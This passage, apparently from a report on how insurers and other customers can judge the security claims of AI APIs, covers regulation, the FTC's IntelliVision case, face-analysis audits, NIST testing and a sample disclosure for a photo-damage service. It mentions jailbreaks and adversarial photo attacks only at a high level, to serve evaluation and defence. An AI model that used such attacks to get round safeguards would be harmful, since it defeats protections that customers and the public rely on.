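President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to models but doesn't require it. The order also disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. The government used export-control law to restrict Fable 5, so the voluntary order gave developers little indication of what the government could do.

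The order introduces a category of "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, this part of the order gave the heads of the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency a 60-day deadline. It ran out on 1 August. The result is probably the framework that the White House announced that month but decided not to publish. If so, customers can't look up whether a model is covered or what its developer agreed to.

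The order also sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. It coordinates the search for software flaws, checks any that are found, and helps to prioritise and distribute patches. An insurer might benefit if the clearinghouse found a flaw in the database behind its claims page, but the order gives the clearinghouse no comparable task for a jailbreak of the insurer's chatbot. The similarly named clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would deal with jailbreaks.

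### IntelliVision and false claims about security

A vendor that none of these AI laws cover can still face legal action for false advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business claims of every kind, and in December 2024 it took action against IntelliVision, a face-recognition company. IntelliVision's software ran in home security systems and touch panels that another company sold, so its position was much like that of an API vendor whose customers build its model into their own products.

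IntelliVision claimed that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could trick the system with a photograph or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. Spoofing is simpler than crafting an adversarial example, since the attacker may only need to hold up a picture of the right face, but IntelliVision's claim is similar to a vendor's promise that its model resists attack.

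The other allegations concerned accuracy, bias and training data. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had zero gender or racial bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST test results undermined the company's claims. An independent public test made the advertising much easier to challenge. No comparable government test exists for jailbreaks or doctored photographs.

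IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not make claims about how well its software works or detects spoofing unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The company has to record:

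- the dates, methods and results of all tests
- the source and number of images, and how many people they show
- whether the tests checked that a living person was present
- how the testers modified the images, for example by changing the lighting
- any information that contradicts the results or calls them into question

These records are close to what an outsider would need to judge a security claim, although the list doesn't mention how many attempts an attacker made or whether the attacker adapted to the defence. The company doesn't have to publish any of them, but it must keep them and give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request.

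If the FTC applied the same standard to jailbreaks, vendors might struggle to meet it, because experts haven't agreed on one reliable test. Vendors could still publish figures, since a narrow claim such as "none of these 300 attacks worked on this version" is much easier to support than "our model can't be jailbroken".

The FTC's order against IntelliVision included no fine. The company risks one only if it violates the order, which lasts at least 20 years. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC announced the case. The order binds only IntelliVision, but other vendors can learn from it what evidence the FTC expects. A company that makes no specific claims faces little risk from this kind of enforcement, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer general assurances such as "we take security seriously" to measurable claims.

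A customer can't sue under the FTC Act, since only the government enforces it. An insurer that lost money because a vendor exaggerated its protection would have to rely on state law or its contract with the vendor. The insurer would be in a stronger position if that contract included the vendor's figure, the test conditions and the model version.

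## Independent audits and what they can settle

A figure in a contract is more useful if someone other than the vendor has measured it. The best evidence that outside measurement also changes commercial APIs comes from face analysis, where researchers tested three named services, told the companies their results, and retested the services the next year.

### Gender Shades and the retest

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label the person in a photograph as male or female. Existing test sets were mostly lighter-skinned faces (80% in one and 86% in another), so a service could do badly on darker faces and still get a high score. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified the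 members' skin on a six-point scale.

Overall, the services were right 88% to 94% of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and poses. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits involved darker-skinned women.

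The companies received the paper, without company names, on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported it. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini sent the same portraits in August 2018 to all three services and to two that the first audit had not covered, Kairos and Amazon's Rekognition.

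| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The test set contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft went from about 56 errors to about four, far too large a drop to be chance. The audit probably deserves a good deal of the credit. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the two companies it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, performed in 2018 much as the named companies had in 2017. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the audit, because the companies may have been working on the problem already, and nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so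 their rate of improvement is unknown. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because none of them would have wanted to be the last to fix the problem.

The new scores may make the services look somewhat better than they are. The researchers hadn't given the companies the portraits but had explained in the paper where to find them, so a company could have tuned its model to these faces. The retest also left out any picture in which a service found no face. This could matter, because Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a congressional committee that face-analysis software had once failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She also noted that the three updated services still did worst on women of colour, and called for outside evaluation of any face-analysis model intended for sensitive uses such as policing, housing or hiring.

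### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest in an AWS blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, ignored Amazon's advice on confidence scores, and used one of the service's features to judge another.

Wood's objection about the version was valid. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, so by the time the paper appeared, the August result no longer described the service on sale. It still fairly described what customers had been using in August.

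To show that the current version was better, Amazon ran its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found "no significant difference in accuracy" between the groups. The sample was much larger than the researchers', but Amazon published neither the photographs nor the error rates. It also sorted people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because skin tone varies widely within any ethnic group. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the November update had fixed the problem or Amazon's test was easier.

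The objection about confidence scores is about which answers to count. Rekognition returns a score with each answer, and customers can lower the error rate by ignoring answers below a threshold they choose. IBM's own version of the test shows how much difference this makes. IBM counted only answers above a 99% confidence threshold and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the retest included every answer and found 17.0%.

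Both figures can be right. Suppose a service labels 100 faces and gets 17 wrong. If the customer discards the 40 least certain answers and only two of the remaining 60 are wrong, the error rate falls from 17% to 3.3%, but 40 faces have no label. A vendor that reports an error rate only for answers above a confidence threshold should also report the share of answers it discarded.

Customers may not follow the vendor's advice either. Amazon told police forces that used Rekognition to match faces to rely only on results with at least 99% confidence. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office in Washington County as saying it used no threshold. The public would have learned little about how that office's searches performed from a test at the recommended setting.

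Wood's remaining objection was that facial analysis, which here means labelling a face as male or female, and facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, use different technology and training data. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs to be checked for harmful bias. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, 26 researchers, including former AWS principal scientist Anima Anandkumar, publicly rejected Amazon's response. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quotes their view that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other".

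Amazon was right that nobody can convert an error rate for one task into an error rate for the other. But the researchers made a weaker claim, which later evidence supported. When NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, it found false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### NIST's standing tests

Amazon also reported that Rekognition had made no false matches when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at the 99% threshold. That sounds impressive, but a system can avoid false matches simply by rarely declaring a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore uses two error rates and ties each one to its conditions:

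- FPIR(*N*, *T*), the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return a match anyway.
- FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), the false negative identification rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to find them.

Here *N* is the number of people in the database, *T* is the confidence threshold and *R* is the number of candidates that someone examines. Raising *T* reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Amazon reported *N*, *T* and a false positive count of zero, but did not say how many true matches Rekognition missed.

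A jailbreak classifier has the same trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests. The notation for its error rates would need to include the attacker's number of attempts, just as NIST's includes *N*.

NIST repeats its tests, so buyers can follow each vendor over time, which a single audit doesn't allow. The 2019 report updated an earlier one with algorithms submitted in November 2018. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all under the same conditions and names the companies in its reports, so buyers can also compare vendors. The reports can also show weaknesses hidden by an average. Buolamwini, for example, cited NIST results from April 2019 that showed lower accuracy for people under 17 and over 71.

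NIST tests what a developer submits, which may differ from what the developer sells through its API. AWS wrote that Rekognition couldn't be downloaded for testing elsewhere because it combined several models with Amazon's own storage and search systems. Gender Shades instead tested live services, using them as an ordinary software developer would. Its results came from the products customers were using, but the researchers had no control over when those products changed.

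An ongoing test of jailbreaks or doctored photographs could combine the two approaches. A public institute could maintain a secret set of attacks, update it regularly, buy access through ordinary customer accounts, and publish results for named services every few months. It would have to test services from the main cloud hosts as well as from the developers.

### What an auditor needs to see

The AI Now Institute explains that researchers commonly divide algorithm audits into three kinds, based on who conducts them and what incentives they have. First-party audits are conducted by a company's own staff, second-party audits by a contractor it hires, and third-party audits by outsiders with no contract. Outsiders are the most independent but usually see the least, so the insurer needs to know both who the auditor was and what they could see.

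| Access | Existence | Coverage | Effectiveness | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sometimes, if a block is visible | Only on the route and account tested | Yes, for the attacks tried | Only by repeating the test |
| Internals: weights, classifier scores, safeguards that can be switched off | Yes | Only on the systems examined | Yes, including each layer's contribution | On the day of the audit |
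| Documents and staff: settings, change records, logs, interviews | Yes, if the records are accurate | Yes, across routes and customers | No, beyond the vendor's own figures | Yes, if the change records are complete |

An auditor who can only send queries sees no more than a customer does, but at least the results apply to the real service.

A failed attack is much better evidence of security when the auditor has access to the model's internals. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a photograph would raise the damage score most, instead of finding them through thousands of queries. If the attack still fails, an outsider with less information will probably fail too, at least with similar methods. The auditor can also switch off the input classifier and repeat the attacks to learn what it contributes. However, the vendor may give the auditor a copy that differs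 from the live service, so the auditor should send the same attacks through a customer's account, or use remote attestation where the vendor offers it.

The insurer can get answers to some of its questions only from documents and staff. For example, it may want to know whether the classifier checks requests that arrive through its cloud host. The vendor's settings list the routes the classifier covers, but that list may be wrong. To test it, the auditor can use the host to send a prompt that should trigger the classifier, then look for the matching entry in the vendor's logs. Staff can explain who reads those entries and what happened the last time the classifier failed.

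### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades and its retest | The researchers' institutions | The researchers | The researchers |
| NIST's face-recognition tests | The US government | NIST | NIST |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | The British government | Mainly the institute | The institute, which shared most results only with government and developers until the end of 2025 |
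| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | METR, within the access Anthropic gave it | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor | The vendor chooses the scope, within set criteria | The vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement |

Even independent researchers can have ties to the companies they test. When Gender Shades appeared, Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's service had done best in the test. The researchers published their method and the source of the portraits, so anyone who suspected favouritism could repeat it. When an auditor can't publish that much, conflicts of interest matter more.

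Government institutes are publicly funded and have more access than ordinary customers. The British and American institutes test some models before release, but they depend on developers' consent, so an institute that embarrasses a developer may find it harder to get the next model. Customers also can't count on seeing the results, as the Fable 5 case showed.

The work of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, shows how much an outside reviewer can examine and where the company can still stop it. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review the same month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report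 had understated the acceleration.

These reviews concern the pace of AI research, so they don't help the insurer judge an API's safeguards. They do show that an auditor with inside access can contradict a company in public, which few bug bounty researchers who sign confidentiality agreements could do. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR helped them by disclosing how much was missing, and a second auditor could help further by reading the redacted evidence and stating whether it supports the conclusion.

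A scale from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers, would make such differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Audits at the lowest level are limited in time and access, much like today's outside tests. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them.

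The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the product is. A thorough audit could find that half of all attacks succeed. An insurer would need both the level and the result, because a 1% attack success rate from a brief test with hand-picked attacks may be less reassuring than a 5% rate from a long test with full access.

An auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh one may not be hired again. Public funding avoids this problem but may not cover every API. As a compromise, vendors could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. The contract could also give the auditor the right to publish after a fixed delay and let the vendor remove details but not conclusions.

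### The argument over secrecy

Vendors that withhold details of their defences can point out that attackers read audit reports too. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares this argument with an older one in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole the whole system. Only the key needed to be secret, and after a theft an army could change its key much more easily than replace every machine. Security engineers have since extended the principle to computers in general, and they use "security by obscurity" to criticise systems that depend on a hidden design.

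Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it functions. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because a secret design gets less outside scrutiny and customers who don't know its limits can't plan for its failures. They don't think a company has to disclose everything, but they particularly want a clear threat model that states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it isn't designed to withstand.

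Vendors have several good arguments for disclosing less than makers of ordinary software do. Withholding a score can make some attacks harder, as the tests on Google's picture filter showed. Publishing a measurement can also make it less useful. If an insurer announced that it checks every claim with a damage score above 80, dishonest claimants would aim for 79. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing how a system works doesn't usually make it less effective.

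AI models can also be hard to fix. In the fuller version of their paper, Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that this makes AI more like biosecurity than computer security. Biologists have more reason than computer security researchers to keep a dangerous discovery quiet, because they can't patch the human body the way developers patch software.

This comparison fits a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't recall the copies. A vendor can update a hosted API quickly, so the comparison fits less well there. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A jailbreak that also works on other companies' models is a harder case and may need an embargo.

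Secrecy also stops fewer attackers than vendors might hope. Neither the image attacks that used substitute models nor Boundary Point Jailbreaking required knowing how the defence worked. Unlike most customers, a determined attacker can spend weeks probing a service to discover what the vendor hasn't disclosed, so secrecy may leave customers knowing less about the defence than the attacker does.

Hall and colleagues use an example from data privacy to show what published attacks can achieve. Companies once released "anonymised" records of people's behaviour, including AOL searches and Netflix viewing histories, assuming that nobody could identify the people in them. Experts had doubted this, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after outsiders identified people in the records. Further research produced differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics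 can reveal about any one person. Organisations now seem less willing to publish such records. These changes did not help the people whose data was already public, because nobody could take it back.

Kerckhoffs' distinction between the system and the key can help an API vendor decide what to keep secret. The vendor can withhold its test prompts and exact classifier thresholds, since these help attackers and are fairly easy to replace. It can publish which safeguards run on which routes, which attacks they are meant to stop, and how often they failed in a test. The model's weights don't fit neatly into either group because they are valuable and expensive to replace. However, an auditor can examine them without publishing them.

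### A one-page disclosure

A useful disclosure of this kind could fit on one page. Here is an example, with made-up figures, for a fictional service called DamageScore, which estimates repair costs from photographs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and route | Model 4.2 with input filter 3.1, default settings, through the vendor's own API |
| Claim tested | Altering a photograph doesn't raise the estimate by more than 20% |
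| Test design | Two testers and a search program altered 600 photographs from settled claims. They saw each estimate and could send up to 50 versions of each photograph |
| Attempts | At most 30,000 queries, on 600 photographs |
| Successes | 6 photographs on the first version, 27 within 50 versions |
| Effect on honest users | The filter rejected 18 of the 600 unaltered photographs |
| Date | 19 to 30 October 2026; the result lapses when the model or filter changes |
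| Auditor | A named laboratory. The vendor paid in advance, and the laboratory chose the photographs and published without the vendor's approval |
| Withheld | The altered photographs and the search program, which another auditor may inspect under a confidentiality agreement |
| Not tested | Text hidden in photographs, model extraction, access through cloud hosts or resellers |

These entries give the insurer enough to estimate its own risk. The testers succeeded with 27 of 600 photographs, or 4.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 6.5%). If claimants can upload a photograph only once and don't see the estimate before they submit the claim, the first-attempt rate of 1% is more relevant. Out of 100 fraudsters a year as skilled as the testers, about one would succeed. If the website shows an instant estimate and lets people try again 50 times, four or five would. The insurer could therefore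 cut its risk substantially by changing its website, without waiting for the vendor to improve the model.

The last two rows matter as much as the results. From them, an insurer that buys DamageScore through a cloud host would know that the test doesn't cover that route, and one that also uses the service to read invoices would know to ask about hidden text. A vendor has to name anything it withholds, so readers can at least judge whether the omission matters to them.

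### What it would cost and how vendors could game it

Filling in the page would take an afternoon, and nearly all the cost would come from the test. If the two testers each work for two weeks at $150 an hour, their time costs $24,000, and 30,000 queries at one cent each add $300. If the vendor updated its model every 11 weeks, the interval between two of OpenAI's releases this autumn, a full test each time would cost about $115,000 a year. This would be a minor expense for a large vendor, but it could be a serious one for a small company with a few dozen customers. Such a company could rerun only the automated attacks after each update and pay for human testers once a year.

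Vendors would have a reason to raise a published score, and they could do so without improving the product, for example by training the model on the test photographs. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the photographs secret and replacing some of them each round, though the vendor will still see in its own logs whatever the auditor sends. Sending the photographs from several ordinary customer accounts, mixed with other traffic, would make them harder to identify. The vendor would then also find it harder to give the auditor a better-protected version than other customers get.

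A vendor could also commission several tests and publish only the best. If DamageScore's true failure rate were 4.5%, the best of five such tests would typically show about 3.5% by chance alone. Pharmaceutical researchers face a similar temptation and register their trials in advance. An auditor could do the same by publicly posting the test design and start date before the first query, so that readers could tell if a result was never published.

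Tightening the filter just for the test would be less effective, because the page also reports how many legitimate photographs the filter rejected.

The hardest problem to prevent is a narrow test. A vendor could have an auditor test only retouched photographs, spend its whole security budget defending against them, and neglect hidden text. The Gender Shades researchers acknowledged that companies may respond to their audits in a similar way, by fixing only the groups and tasks measured. To counter this, customers could take turns choosing the next test. If the insurer and a few other DamageScore customers jointly paid for one test a year, the vendor wouldn't know in advance which weakness they would pick.
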